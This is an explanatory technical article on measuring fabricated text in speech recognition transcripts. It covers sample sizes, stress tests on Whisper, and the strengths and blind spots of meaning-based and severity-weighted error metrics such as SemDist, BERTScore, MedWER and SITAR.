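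Comparing two systems takes many more. To detect a difference between true rates p₁ and p₂, a tester needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

utterances per system. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the systems are equal, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference when it is real.

| True rates | Utterances per system |
|---|---|
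| 10% and 5% | 430 |
| 2% and 1% | 2,300 |
| 1% and 0.5% | 4,700 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 47,000 |

At ten seconds each, 4,700 utterances is about 13 hours of audio. Atwany and colleagues used 1,000 utterances from each set of recordings. That is enough to detect the large differences they found on meetings, but it would reliably distinguish a system with a true fabrication rate of 1% only from one with a rate of about 2.7% or more.

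Harmful fabrications are even rarer. Koenecke and colleagues judged 38% of the fabrications they found to be potentially harmful. If a system fabricates on 1% of utterances and the same share of its fabrications is potentially harmful, the rate of potentially harmful fabrications is 0.38%. Distinguishing that rate from one half as large takes about 12,400 utterances per system.

These figures assume that utterances are independent, but recordings of the same person tend to succeed or fail together. The 6,185 segments that Mei and colleagues used came from 537 speakers, or about 11.5 each. A standard adjustment multiplies the required sample by

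1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of segments per speaker and ρ measures how alike one speaker's segments are, from 0 for no more alike than anyone else's to 1 for identical. If ρ were only 0.05, the multiplier would be about 1.5, and the tester would need around 7,200 utterances instead of 4,700. Recruiting more speakers would help more than recording the same ones for longer.

An imperfect detector increases the number of utterances needed far more. With the error rates that GPT-4o mini had on HALAS, a detector would flag 27.0% of utterances from a system that fabricates on 1% of them, and 26.8% from a system that fabricates on 0.5%. Detecting that difference would take about 950,000 utterances per system. Even with the best detector from Jasiński and colleagues, it would take about 85,000. Clear speech produces fewer false alarms, so it would require far fewer utterances.

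### Provoking fabrications with stress tests

Researchers can use smaller samples if they make fabrications more common. In their 2025 experiments, Barański and colleagues took 80 short recordings that Whisper large-v3 had transcribed correctly and added non-speech sounds before or after the speech, or both.

| Length of added sound | Transcripts with a detected fabrication |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0% |
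| 1 second | 0.3% |
| 10 seconds | 11.9% |
| 20 seconds | 27.8% |
| 30 seconds | 44.5% |

The rate rose noticeably once a recording passed 30 seconds, the most that Whisper processes at once. At a rate of 44.5%, a tester would need only about 70 independent utterances per system to detect a halving. (The experiment produced 416,000 altered files, but because they all came from the same 80 recordings of speech, they carry much less information than that number suggests.)

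Stress tests are good for finding causes and comparing settings. Whisper can track several candidate transcripts at once before outputting one. When Barański and colleagues raised the number of candidates from one to five, the rate of detected fabrications rose from 19.5% to 28.2%. Adding silence instead of sounds also caused fabrications, in 17.1% of transcripts.

The way a study detects fabrications can distort its results. This study counted a transcript if it contained a loop or a phrase from a list of Whisper's common inventions, so it missed any new invention. The researchers then tested a remedy that deletes loops and phrases on the same list, and the detected rate fell to 0.0%. That was almost inevitable, because the remedy removes everything the detector flags. The WER, which doesn't depend on the list, fell from 104.8% to 17.1%, so the remedy did help. Software that cuts out the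 non-speech parts before transcription lowered the WER further, to 8.0%, with a detected rate of 0.2%.

A stress-test rate says little about everyday use unless one knows how often the stressful condition occurs. The overall rate is a weighted sum,

overall rate = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

where each r is the fabrication rate under one condition and each w is the share of recordings in that condition. If 1% of a company's recordings had 30 seconds of added noise and the rest had none, a rate of 44.5% under stress would add only about 0.4 percentage points overall. If the company removed non-speech audio first, the addition would be smaller still.

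The ranking of systems may not carry over from one kind of recording to another either. Atwany and colleagues included recordings with noise designed to mislead speech recognisers. Of the 17 models in their main results table, Qwen2-Audio had the lowest fabrication rate on those recordings, 46.7%, but the highest on YouTube conversation, 32.1%. A buyer who relied on the misleading recordings would have chosen the model that fabricated most often on YouTube conversation. HuBERT had the highest rate on the misleading recordings and the lowest on YouTube conversation, air traffic control and speech recorded at home. The language model that did the labelling probably exaggerated HuBERT's failures by counting garbled text as fabrication, but that doesn't explain Qwen2-Audio's result.

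Running the same audio several times is a gentler kind of stress test. It reveals fabrications that appear only occasionally, but it also raises the rate, because each run gives the system another chance to fail. In the audit by Koenecke and colleagues, about 1.2% of segments had a fabrication in a single run and 1.4% in at least one of two. If an utterance has a probability r of producing a fabrication in each run, the chance of at least one in k runs is

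1 − (1 − r)^k

Suppose that 5% of utterances each have a 20% chance of producing a fabrication in any given run. On average, 1% of utterances will produce one in a single run, but about 4.5% will do so at least once in ten runs. If instead 1% of utterances always produce a fabrication and the rest never do, the rate is 1% however many runs there are. A rate from repeated runs is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester also reports the number of runs and the single-run rate.

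## Metrics that compare meaning

Researchers have proposed many alternatives to word error rate (WER) that are meant to weight each error by how much it changes the meaning. The best of them match readers' judgments more often than WER does. But their designers mostly wanted to avoid penalizing harmless differences, such as a dropped "um", which is a different problem from detecting fabrication. Some of these metrics penalize an invented sentence less than WER does.

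Three cases help to tell the two problems apart:

- A dropped negation. A TED speaker said "There are no new memories added; you have not changed the story", and a version of the recogniser Qwen3-ASR left out "not". The example comes from Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SMART*.
- A harmless paraphrase. "Um, let's maybe just open the window?" becomes "Let's open the window?", an example from Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-Like Interactive Speech Recognition with Agentic Correction and Semantic Evaluation*.
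- An invented sentence. A system gets the whole TED sentence right and then adds "He killed a number of people." Whisper did invent those words in the audit by Koenecke and colleagues, though after a different sentence.

### Counting words differently

Word information lost (WIL) is the oldest of these proposals. If H is the number of correctly matched words, N the number of words in the reference and P the number in the output, then

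WIL = 1 − (H / N) × (H / P)

The first fraction is the share of the reference that the system got right, and the second is the share of the output that is right. In *An Information Theoretic Measure of Sequence Recognition Performance*, Morris (2003) wanted a score that could not exceed 100% and that treated insertions and deletions alike. He started from mutual information, which measures how much the output reveals about the true words. An exact calculation needs a table of how often the system turned each word into each other word. Scorers usually keep only the totals of matches, substitutions, insertions and deletions, so Morris spread each total evenly over its part of the table. With a large vocabulary, the matches then dominate the result, and dividing by the maximum gives the formula above.

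In *From WER and RIL to MER and WIL*, Morris, Maier and Green (2004) argued that, except in dictation, the proportion of information communicated matters more than the effort of correcting the text. But they define information purely statistically, so their metric, word information lost (WIL), treats every wrong word alike, whatever it means.

The embedding error rate (EmbER) takes meaning into account one word at a time. Embeddings are the lists of numbers that cosine similarity compares, and words used in similar ways have similar embeddings. *Qualitative Evaluation of Language Model Rescoring in Automatic Speech Recognition* (Bañeras-Roux, Rouvier and colleagues, 2026) calculates EmbER like WER, except that a substitution counts as only 0.1 errors if the two words' embeddings have a cosine similarity above 0.4. Other substitutions still count as 1, as do insertions and deletions. "Patricia"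 for "Patrick" should therefore add less to the error rate than "playing" for "Patrick".

All the scores in this table are computed from the formulas, after removing punctuation:

| Metric | Dropped "not" | Harmless paraphrase | Invented sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| WER | 8.3% | 42.9% | 50.0% |
| Character error rate | 6.5% | 40.0% | 46.8% |
| WIL | 8.3% | 42.9% | 33.3% |
| EmbER | 8.3% | 42.9% | 50.0% |

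The reversed meaning scores best on every metric. WIL also penalizes the invented killing less than the missing fillers, because its upper limit reduces the penalty for insertions. Sixty invented words would give a WER of 500% but a WIL of only 83%.

EmbER gives the same score as WER in all three cases because none of them involves a substitution. It gives less weight to substitutions between words with similar embeddings, but some of those are serious errors. "Is" and "isn't" appear in similar contexts, so their embeddings are probably similar enough that transcribing "is bleeding" as "isn't bleeding" would count as only a tenth of an error.

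EmbER is more useful for checking whether a lower WER means a better transcript. Bañeras-Roux and colleagues used language models to reorder a French recogniser's candidate transcripts. WER fell by 14.3%, EmbER by 12.5% and two metrics based entirely on embeddings by 8% to 9%. The reordering seems to have fixed small errors more often than serious ones.

### SemDist: one embedding per sentence

Semantic distance, or SemDist, compares whole sentences. Kim, Arora and colleagues (2021), in *Semantic Distance*, put each text through RoBERTa, a language model that produces 768 numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word). They average these into one embedding for the reference and one for the output, and then calculate

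SemDist = 1 − cos(reference, output)

A score of 0 means that the embeddings point in the same direction. These are scores that they computed:

| Reference | Output | SemDist |
|---|---|---|
| this is a cat | this is the cat | 0.0077 |
| this is a cat | this is a cap | 0.0157 |
| she is so cute | he is so cute | 0.0031 |
| she is so cute | heat is so cute | 0.0112 |
| we hitting that new club tonight girl | we had new clubs tonight girl | 0.0167 |
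| we hitting that new club tonight girl | we had not new clubs tonight girl | 0.0219 |

Within each pair, the better transcript has the lower score, whereas WER could not have shown which cat transcript was better. Comparisons between pairs are less reassuring, because changing "a" to "the" scores more than twice as much as changing "she" to "he", which makes the remark about somebody else. In the last pair, the added "not" contradicts the speaker but raises the distance by only 0.0052, less than the harmless change of article does in the shorter sentence about the cat. Kim and colleagues present this pair as a success because the output with "not" has the higher score.

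A later paper has a clearer reversal. Kim, Le and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating User Perception of Speech Recognition System Quality with Semantic Distance Metric*, multiply SemDist by 1,000 to make it easier to read. For the command "set an alarm for 7 am", the output "set a alarm" scores 0.7 and "cancel an alarm" scores 38. The order is right. However, the same paper estimates that users find a transcript good enough at a SemDist of around 50, so the cancelled alarm would pass. (The paper tests four versions of the metric and does not say which one produced each of these scores, so the two figures may not be on quite the same scale.)

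Averaging also dilutes an invented sentence. Suppose that an output has n correct words followed by k invented ones. Suppose too that the two parts have average embeddings of equal length that are completely unrelated, with a cosine of zero. The embedding of the whole output then leans towards the longer part, and

SemDist = 1 − n / √(n² + k²)

When n is much larger than k, this is roughly k²/2n², whereas WER is k/n. Doubling the correct passage therefore halves the WER but cuts SemDist to about a quarter. With the six invented words about a killing:

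| Correct words before the invention | WER (computed) | SemDist (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 50% | 0.106 |
| 24 | 25% | 0.030 |
| 48 | 12.5% | 0.008 |
| 96 | 6.3% | 0.002 |

The segments in the second Whisper audit averaged about 49 words. At that length, the invented killing would score about the same as writing "the" instead of "a" in the sentence about the cat. Real embeddings would give somewhat different scores, because the invented words also change the numbers for the words around them. But unrelated sentences usually have a cosine well above zero, which would lower the scores further.

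### BERTScore and SeMaScore: matching the parts

BERTScore avoids some of this dilution by comparing tokens. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, designed it for machine translation and image captions. Each token gets an embedding that depends on its context. Recall is the average, over the reference tokens, of each one's similarity to its closest match in the output. Precision is the same average over the output tokens:

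R = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

P = (1/M) Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

where the x are the N reference tokens and the y are the M output tokens. The score is 2PR / (P + R), and higher is better. Invented words lower the precision because nothing in the reference matches them well.

They don't lower it by much, though, since even unrelated words tend to have similar embeddings. Sasindran, Yelchuri and Prabhakar (2024), in *SeMaScore*, report a BERTScore of 0.98 for "Something" when the speaker said "Smoking". Zhang and colleagues offer a rescaling that subtracts the average score b of randomly paired sentences:

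rescaled score = (score − b) / (1 − b)

The pair still scores 0.86 after rescaling, which implies that random sentences score about 0.86 before rescaling. Rescaling spreads the scores out without changing their order.

BERTScore can also give rare words more weight. This would probably help with a fabrication full of unusual words, but a dropped negation would count for even less because "not" is one of the most common words in English.

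SeMaScore adds a penalty for spelling. It works in four steps:

1. Align the two texts by character and cut them into matching segments, so that "sandwich" can pair with "sand wich".
2. Calculate the cosine similarity of each pair of segments.
3. Multiply it by 1 minus the pair's match error rate, the capped error rate described earlier, counted here in characters.
4. Average the results, giving more weight to segments whose embeddings are close to that of the whole reference.

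With this penalty, the score for "Something" in place of "Smoking" drops to 0.3. The output "Thank you thank thank thank lord" for "Thank you lord" scores 0.62, compared with 0.89 on BERTScore.

Averaging can understate the severity of an invented sentence. The sum covers only segments that contain part of the reference, so extra words are either grouped into one of those segments or not counted. If all the invented words are grouped with the last word of a twelve-word reference sentence, they can ruin at most one segment in twelve, however long the invention is.

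The scores below are illustrative. The BERTScore values are based on assumed similarities of 1 for matched words and 0.85 for unmatched ones. The SeMaScore values are based on the assumptions that weights are equal, cosine similarities are 1, and missing or extra words join the nearest segment.

| Metric (higher is better) | Dropped "not" | Harmless paraphrase | Invented sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
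| BERTScore | 0.994 | 0.967 | 0.974 |
| SeMaScore | 0.967 | 0.723 | 0.929 |

The dropped negation again scores best and the harmless paraphrase worst. A good embedding model might score the missing fillers more favorably than assumed here, but SeMaScore's spelling penalty would stay the same.

SeMaScore does separate some systems that WER cannot. Sasindran and colleagues made three sets of transcripts with the same WER of 27%:

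| Set | BERTScore | SeMaScore | Errors in names and similar terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real recogniser output | 0.94 | 0.85 | 49% |
| Mostly harmless errors | 0.94 | 0.87 | 21% |
| Keywords removed or replaced | 0.90 | 0.64 | 59% |

SeMaScore ranks the sets correctly, but the differences between their scores are harder to interpret. The first two sets are only 0.02 apart, although one has more than twice as many errors in names.

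### Turning a distance back into a count

A SemDist of 0.02 has no clear meaning in terms of words or letters. *A Paradigm for Interpreting Metrics and Identifying Critical Errors* (Bañeras-Roux, Rouvier and colleagues, 2026) therefore converts such scores into a number of corrections. Its minimum edit distance method corrects the output one error at a time, trying every combination, and recalculates a chosen metric after each correction. The score is the smallest number of corrections that brings the metric below a threshold for "acceptable".

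The number of corrections required should be zero for a harmless paraphrase, but it may also be zero for a reversed meaning. On Kim and colleagues' scale, "cancel an alarm" scores 38, so a threshold of 50 would require no corrections. An invented sentence in a long passage could pass in the same way.

The method's agreement with human readers depends heavily on the threshold. When Bañeras-Roux and colleagues used SemDist inside the method and counted corrections in words, the result agreed with unanimous readers on 67.9% of comparisons at the best threshold they tried and on 30.9% at a much higher one. SemDist alone agreed on 88.8% and WER on 62.5%, so converting SemDist to a word count removed most of its advantage. Counting corrections in characters preserved more of that advantage, with 79.4% agreement. Bañeras-Roux and colleagues conclude that people judge a transcript more by the severity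 of its errors than by their number.

Fabrications also greatly increase the computation the method needs. An output with n errors has 2ⁿ possible combinations of corrections. Five errors need at most 32 calculations, but a twelve-word insertion can need 4,096 and a fifty-word one about a quadrillion. A shortcut works for metrics such as WER and EmbER, where each correction always has the same effect, but not for SemDist or BERTScore.

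### Asking a language model for a yes or no

The most direct approach is to ask a language model whether the output preserves the meaning of the reference. Google researchers did this for people with speech impairments, in a method now known as LATTEScore and described in *Assessing ASR performance with meaning preservation* (Tomanek and Martín, 2024). People compared 4,731 faulty transcripts with their references and labelled whether each transcript preserved the meaning. The researchers then tuned a large model, PaLM, on 80% of these pairs. They score a new pair by how strongly the model favours "yes" over "no" as its next word.

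On the test pairs, this had an AUC of 0.90, so a transcript that kept the meaning scored higher than one that lost it nine times in ten. A much smaller model, Gemini Nano-1, reached 0.88. It did about as well in French and Spanish, although all its training pairs were in English. *Large Language Models as a Proxy For Human Evaluation*, the original paper, reports that tuned language models were better substitutes for human evaluators than typical sentence-similarity metrics.

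Jiang and colleagues turn the same question into an error rate. Their sentence-level semantic error rate (S²ER) is

S²ER = utterances whose meaning was not preserved / all utterances

They question the LLM judge in three rounds. In each round, they ask the same question twice, swapping the order of the two texts the second time. A round counts as a yes only if both answers are yes, and the utterance passes if at least two rounds count as a yes.

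The harmless paraphrase passes by their own account. A competent judge should fail the transcript that drops "not". It is less certain that a judge would fail the invented sentence, because the instructions focus on the main intent and key content. If someone asks an assistant to open a window and the transcript adds "thank you for watching", the main intent is still clear, so a judge could reasonably pass it. But a doctor or a court would want to know about the extra words.

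To check the judge against people, Jiang and colleagues had 25 non-experts and 5 experts label 120 utterances. The judge's correlation with the average human label was between 0.83 and 0.90 on the three sets of recordings, slightly higher than the experts' correlation. Three rounds of voting did a little better than one, and further rounds did not help.

Gu and colleagues found a less favorable result when they tested several metrics on 600 short stretches where output and reference differed. Five people marked whether each difference was consequential, and about 30% were.

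| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 21% | 91% |
| SeMaScore | 26% | 91% |
| Judge from Jiang and colleagues | 30% | 96% |
| Plain question to a language model | 76% | 73% |
| Structured questions with surrounding context (SMART) | 86% | 83% |

Even with thresholds chosen on the test data, BERTScore and SeMaScore flagged nearly everything. The judge from Jiang and colleagues did much the same, perhaps because its voting rule requires repeated agreement to accept a transcript. These methods score whole utterances, so short fragments put them at a disadvantage. Still, the last three rows all use DeepSeek-V4-Flash and differ only in how the researchers asked the question.

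Results also depend on the language model used. SMART's F1 ranged from 77% to 84% across four models. *LASER* (2025) uses a language model to assign penalties to errors in Hindi and other Indian languages. Its scores follow human ratings closely, but the same transcript sometimes gets different scores on different runs, even with the same model. It is also slower than other metrics.

### Do readers agree?

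The main test of these metrics is whether they prefer the same transcripts as people do. For a French dataset, Bañeras Roux, Wottawa and colleagues (2026), in *HATS*, showed 143 volunteers a written reference and two faulty transcripts of it, and asked which was better. Of the 1,000 comparisons, 371 were unanimous:

| Metric | Agreed with readers | Tied | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WER | 63% | 23% | 14% |
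| EmbER | 73% | 12% | 15% |
| Character error rate | 77% | 17% | 6% |
| BERTScore, three models | 80–84% | 0% | 16–20% |
| SemDist, six models | 65–90% | 0% | 10–35% |

WER's 63% makes it look worse than it is, because the researchers counted ties as failures and chose many pairs for their equal WERs. The character error rate (CER) picked the wrong transcript in 6% of comparisons, against 10% for the best version of SemDist.

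SemDist also depends heavily on the model behind it. Its agreement with readers dropped from 90% to 65%, below that of CER, when the researchers swapped one French model for another. *Evaluation of Automatic Speech Recognition Using Generative Large Language Models* extends the test to newer models. GPT-4.1 chose the readers' favourite in 94% of the unanimous comparisons, while the tiny Qwen3-0.6B did so in 50%. A model that judges well doesn't necessarily supply good embeddings. Qwen3.5-27B agreed with readers 91% of the time when asked to choose, but SemDist built on its embeddings agreed only 59% to 78% of the time, depending on which tokens were averaged.

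Sharma and colleagues repeated the experiment in English. Their dataset, HATS-en, has 1,000 comparisons of transcripts that four recognisers produced from the clean test recordings of LibriSpeech. The 119 annotators read the reference without hearing the audio. They had to choose the transcript that better preserved the meaning, read more fluently and was easier to understand. They could not declare a tie.

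The annotators were unanimous on 48.1% of comparisons, compared with the 25% expected from random choices. On the unanimous comparisons, WER matched their choice 75.5% of the time and CER 86.3%. WER did better than it did in French, probably in part because some English pairs include a perfect transcript, which any metric would score as the better one.

Sharma and colleagues then tried BERTScore and SemDist with many language models, taking embeddings from different layers of each model and, for SemDist, averaging them in different ways. WER matched human judgments least often. The best BERTScore did better than WER but not CER. The best SemDist, which used the model BLOOM-3b, matched human judgments most often, and its lead over WER was far too large to be chance. Its lead over CER was not statistically significant (p = 0.24) and is probably overstated, since they chose the best of many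 settings using the same comparisons they used to measure the lead.

They therefore recommend CER as the default metric, with a validated version of SemDist beside it. CER takes very little computation, and a rate of wrong characters is easy to understand. The best SemDist setting depends on the model, the layer and the averaging method, and no single model was best throughout. Two laboratories that both report "SemDist" may have measured different things, so their scores may lack one of WER's main advantages, which is that results can be compared between laboratories.

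This advice is sensible for anyone who wants an easy-to-compute score that matches readers' preferences. It doesn't help much with the three hard cases, because CER ranks the dropped "not", the paraphrase and the invented sentence in the same order as WER.

### Harmless errors and invented ones

We can learn little about fabrication from any of this evidence. HATS-en uses clear audiobook recordings. Its 2,000 transcripts would contain about six fabrications at the 0.3% rate that Atwany and colleagues found for Whisper large-v3 on such speech, and only one of the four recognisers is a version of Whisper. A metric could miss every fabrication and still do well on this test. On HALAS, where fabrications are common, the meaning-based metrics separated fabricated from clean clips only slightly better than WER did, if at all.

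Meaning-based metrics mainly correct WER's excessive penalty for harmless errors. In an example from Kim and colleagues, transcribing "I smell hot dogs" as "I smell hotdogs" gives a WER of 50% but a SemDist of 0.00. This improvement could also help reveal serious errors by removing some of the noise that hides them. But the figure usually reported is still an average, so it can hide rare fabrications, as WER does. Jiang and colleagues report an S²ER of 21.5% for Qwen3-ASR on a set of English recordings, and fabrications on one utterance in a hundred would account for at most one of those 21.5 percentage points.

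A language model could separate the cases by testing whether each text follows from the other, a task called natural language inference. An output with an invented sentence doesn't follow from the reference, but the reference still follows from the output. A dropped sentence gives the opposite result. A reversed negation fails in both directions, and a harmless paraphrase should pass in both. Phukon, Zheng and Hasegawa-Johnson (2025), in *Aligning ASR Evaluation with Human and LLM Judgments*, already use inference alongside measures of meaning and sound, though their aim is to measure how intelligible transcripts of disordered speech are. Reporting the two directions separately would give a rough count of additions and omissions, although a misheard name would fail both tests, as a reversed negation does.

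## Metrics that weight errors by severity

A severity-weighted metric gives each error a weight and adds up the weights, so an invented accusation can count for more than a dropped "um". Choosing the weights is the hard part. Researchers have used fixed lists of important words, experts' labels, and language models that judge each error separately, but they have done little testing of any of these methods on invented sentences.

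The general form is

weighted error rate = (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) / N

where each w is the cost of one error, n is the number of errors and N is the number of words in the reference transcript. Word error rate (WER) is the special case in which every cost is 1. If the costs matched the real harm of each error, the result would be the expected harm per word spoken.

Translation researchers have graded errors this way for years. *LQM* (2026), a scheme for grading machine translations, gives a minor error a cost of 1, a major one 5 and a critical one 25, and turns the total into a score out of 100:

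score = max(0, 100 × (1 − total cost / words in the translation))

In a 50-word translation, one critical error lowers the score to 50 and a second lowers it to 0. A third leaves it at 0, so this score has the same weakness as a capped WER.

### The break-even weight

Take a new pair of systems. System A gets 7.0% of words wrong, all through ordinary errors. System B has 6.6% ordinary errors and also inserts fabricated words equal to 0.2% of the words spoken. B's WER is 6.8%, so B wins. If a fabricated word costs w times as much as an ordinary error, the weighted rates are

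A = 7.0 and B = 6.6 + 0.2w

and B loses as soon as w is greater than 2.

| Cost of a fabricated word | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain WER) | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| 2 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 5 | 7.0 | 7.6 |
| 25 | 7.0 | 11.6 |

In 6,000 words of speech, B invents one twelve-word sentence and makes 24 fewer ordinary errors than A. Anyone who prefers B therefore assumes that the invented sentence does less harm than 24 ordinary errors. That may be true if the invented text is "thanks for watching", but it is unlikely if the text is a diagnosis.

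B can lose even if only some of its fabrications are serious. Koenecke and colleagues judged 38% of Whisper's fabrications to be potentially harmful. If the other 62% are weighted like ordinary errors and all fabrications are equally long, the harmful ones need a weight of only about 3.6 per word to bring the average to 2.

For any two systems where one makes fewer ordinary errors and the other fabricates less, the break-even weight is

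w* = (difference in ordinary error rates) / (difference in fabricated word rates)

If A's ordinary error rate were 9.0%, w* would be 12, and preferring A would mean judging one invented sentence worse than 144 ordinary errors. Severity weights matter most when the systems' error rates are close.

### Fixed lists of important words

One way to weight errors is to decide in advance which words matter. *MedWER* (Behling, 2026) uses a list of 19,373 terms for drugs, diagnoses, symptoms and causes of injury, compiled from public Canadian and American sources. The software removes every unlisted word from both the reference and the output, then calculates an ordinary word error rate on what is left. Listed terms therefore have a weight of 1 and all other words 0. A multi-word name counts as one unit, so writing "insulin lispro" for "insulin glargine" gets no credit for "insulin".

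Medical terms make up only 2.70% of the words in PriMock57, a collection of mock doctor's appointments. An error in one of those terms therefore changes the medical score roughly 37 times as much as it changes WER. Behling tested several systems on PriMock57 and on Eka, a set of recordings in accented English with many drug names:

| System | Eka, WER | Eka, medical terms | PriMock57, WER | PriMock57, medical terms |
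|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshine base | 22.3% | 30.6% | 20.2% | 25.2% |
| Whisper base.en | 23.0% | 30.8% | 19.1% | 23.4% |
| MedASR | 17.9% | 18.6% | 42.8% | 24.5% |

MedASR is a model trained on doctors' dictation. In the mock appointments, its word error rate (WER) is more than twice that of the other models, but its error rate on medical terms is about the same as theirs.

A list like this can catch an invented drug, because the software counts any listed drug that the speaker never mentioned as an insertion. But an invented sentence with no listed term is removed before scoring. "He killed a number of people" and the sexual assault that Whisper added to a story about a cat would probably not count as errors. Whisper's "hyperactivated antibiotics" would count only if the list included "antibiotics", because no list of real drugs contains a made-up one. Negations are presumably removed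 too, so the software would treat "no chest pain" and "chest pain" as identical.

The list also misses many medical terms, covering only 20.2% of those that people had marked in the Eka recordings. Behling attributes this to the list's narrower scope and to Indian brand names missing from the Canadian sources. Moonshine's error rates were still fairly close, at 28.3% with the list and 24.5% with the human markings.

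In return, two laboratories that use the same version will always get the same score, and no language model can change it. A longer list would catch more errors, but nobody can list in advance every harmful thing a system might invent.

### Asking doctors

Experts can judge errors that no list made in advance would include. For *WER is Unaware*, two ophthalmologists compared 298 patient utterances with their faulty transcripts. The utterances came from 21 follow-up calls after cataract surgery and 21 mock appointments in general practice. The doctors judged whether someone with only the transcript would understand the patient's condition differently. They scored each transcript 0 for no change, 1 for a change with minimal clinical impact and 2 for a change with significant impact.

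They agreed on 79% of the utterances. Cohen's kappa corrects such a figure for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Most errors had no clinical impact, so two doctors assigning labels at random in the same proportions would have agreed about 54% of the time. That gives a kappa of (0.79 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or 0.54, which researchers usually call moderate. Most disagreements were between labels 0 and 1. The two doctors then met and agreed on one label for each case.

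WER was only weakly related to these labels. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two orderings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.21 for WER and 0.23 for both character error rate and BERTScore. The best of the 28 metrics, a small model that tests whether each text follows from the other, reached 0.42.

The choice of utterances probably made WER look worse than it would in ordinary use. The researchers left out perfect transcripts and added bad ones, so the average WER was about 50%. On a normal mix, WER would at least separate the many perfect transcripts from the rest.

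In one pair of cases, all 28 metrics gave the better score to the transcript with the more dangerous error. A doctor asked a patient with shallow breathing whether their lips were swelling or their throat was closing up. The patient answered "Not throat" and said they could feel something in the lips. The transcript had "not so", which no longer rules out a life-threatening reaction. Its WER was 12%. Another patient, asked about nausea, said they had "been feeling fine", and the system wrote "it's sitting fine". The doctors saw no clinical impact from this error, but the transcript's WER was 33%.

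### Training a judge on the doctors' labels

Doctors cannot label every transcript, so the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model, imitate them. An automatic procedure repeatedly rewrote the model's instructions and kept the versions that did best on labelled examples. It scored each answer with this table:

| Doctors' label | Judge says 0 | Judge says 1 | Judge says 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
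| 0, no impact | 1.2 | 0.3 | −1.0 |
| 1, minimal impact | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 2, significant impact | −1.2 | 0.4 | 1.5 |

The table is asymmetric because missing a significant error costs more than raising a false alarm (−1.2 against −1.0). The difference is small, though. Suppose the judge thinks there is a 30% chance that an error is significant and a 70% chance that it has no impact. Its expected score is

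- 0.7 × 1.2 − 0.3 × 1.2 = 0.48 for answering 0
- 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.33 for answering 1
- −0.7 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 1.5 = −0.25 for answering 2

The best answer is "no impact", despite a 30% chance of a significant error. A hospital that wanted to review every such case would need to penalize misses much more heavily.

The judge matched the doctors' agreed labels on 90% of the 50 test cases, with a kappa of 0.816. The test set was small because the researchers had used the other 248 cases to develop the judge. The 95% confidence intervals run from 82% to 96% for accuracy and from 0.65 to 0.93 for kappa. The two doctors scored 94% and 80% on the same cases, but the agreed labels came from their own discussion, so the comparison favours them.

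It is also unclear how well the judge would handle fabrications. The transcripts came from Google's Chirp and Deepgram's Nova-3, and Mei and colleagues had found no fabrications from Chirp in their audit, so the 298 cases may contain very few. The doctors were also instructed to give a 0 to any change in meaning unrelated to the patient's condition, so an invented remark about the race of a patient's neighbours would count as having no impact. That rule may suit a clinical study, but it would work poorly for a court transcript.

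### Judging each error separately

With the structured questions of their SMART method, Gu and colleagues label each stretch where the output differs from the reference as consequential or inconsequential. The lexical version of their semantic impact error rate (SIER) is then

SIER = wrong words in consequential stretches / words in the reference

This is WER with a cost of 1 for errors that matter and 0 for the rest. (For Chinese, the researchers count characters in place of words.)

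Weighting errors by severity can change which system scores better. Qwen3-ASR-Filetrans had a lower plain error rate than Doubao Filetrans (9.64% against 11.13%) but a higher SIER (3.60% against 3.42%). The reversal is not very solid, because Qwen still had a smaller share of utterances with a consequential error (56.8% against 62.1%), a measure Gu and colleagues also report.

SIER also still depends on length, so six consequential wrong words count six times as much as one, even if the one is a missing "not".

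### Letting the worst error set the score

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SITAR*, avoid this by scoring differences instead of words. They assign each difference between the reference and the output to a tier:

- **Tier 0:** the wording differs but the situation is the same.
- **Tier 1:** a reader would understand something different, but the intended outcome is the same.
- **Tier 2:** the outcome changes, for example because someone would make a different decision.

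The most serious difference sets the base score β, which is normally its tier number. (It moves by a third when the language models that did the labelling disagreed.) Further differences add less and less. For n differences in the same tier,

S = β + (1 − ρⁿ⁻¹) / 3, with ρ ≈ 0.68

Lu and colleagues use a longer formula for mixtures of tiers. Any number of lesser errors scores lower than one error that changes the outcome. For example, seven tier 1 errors score 1.3, while one tier 2 error scores 2. They then divide the scores by 7/3 so that they run from 0 to 1.

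The table shows how these metrics would score the dropped negation, harmless paraphrase and invented killing from the comparison of meaning-based metrics, assuming that none of the words is on the MedWER list and that SMART's judge labels each case sensibly. The SITAR figures come from the formula.

| Metric | Dropped "not" | Harmless paraphrase | Invented sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| WER | 8.3% | 42.9% | 50.0% |
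| MedWER, errors counted | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SIER | 8.3% | 0% | 50.0% |
| SITAR, if serious errors are tier 1 | 0.43 | 0 to 0.05 | 0.43 |
| SITAR, if serious errors are tier 2 | 0.86 | 0 to 0.05 | 0.86 |

Unlike WER, SIER and SITAR both rank the paraphrase below the two serious errors. SITAR gives the missing word and the invented sentence the same score if they are in the same tier.

In practice, users get an approximation of the formula. Lu and colleagues trained a small language model on 12,347 scored examples so that scoring takes little compute and always gives the same result. The model's median score was 0.51 for test sentences with a single tier 1 error and 0.68 for those with a single tier 2 error, while the formula gives 0.43 and 0.86. The middle half of the model's scores ran from 0.39 to 0.64 for tier 1 and from 0.57 to 0.76 for tier 2. Because these ranges overlap, the model does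 not always score an outcome-changing error as worse than a lesser one.

The model's predictions matched the final severity labels for 84% of the pairs of transcripts of the same sentence. That figure is probably somewhat high, because the researchers had used the model's predictions to choose 30 test sentences out of 35 and used a model's prediction to settle cases where the two human annotators disagreed.

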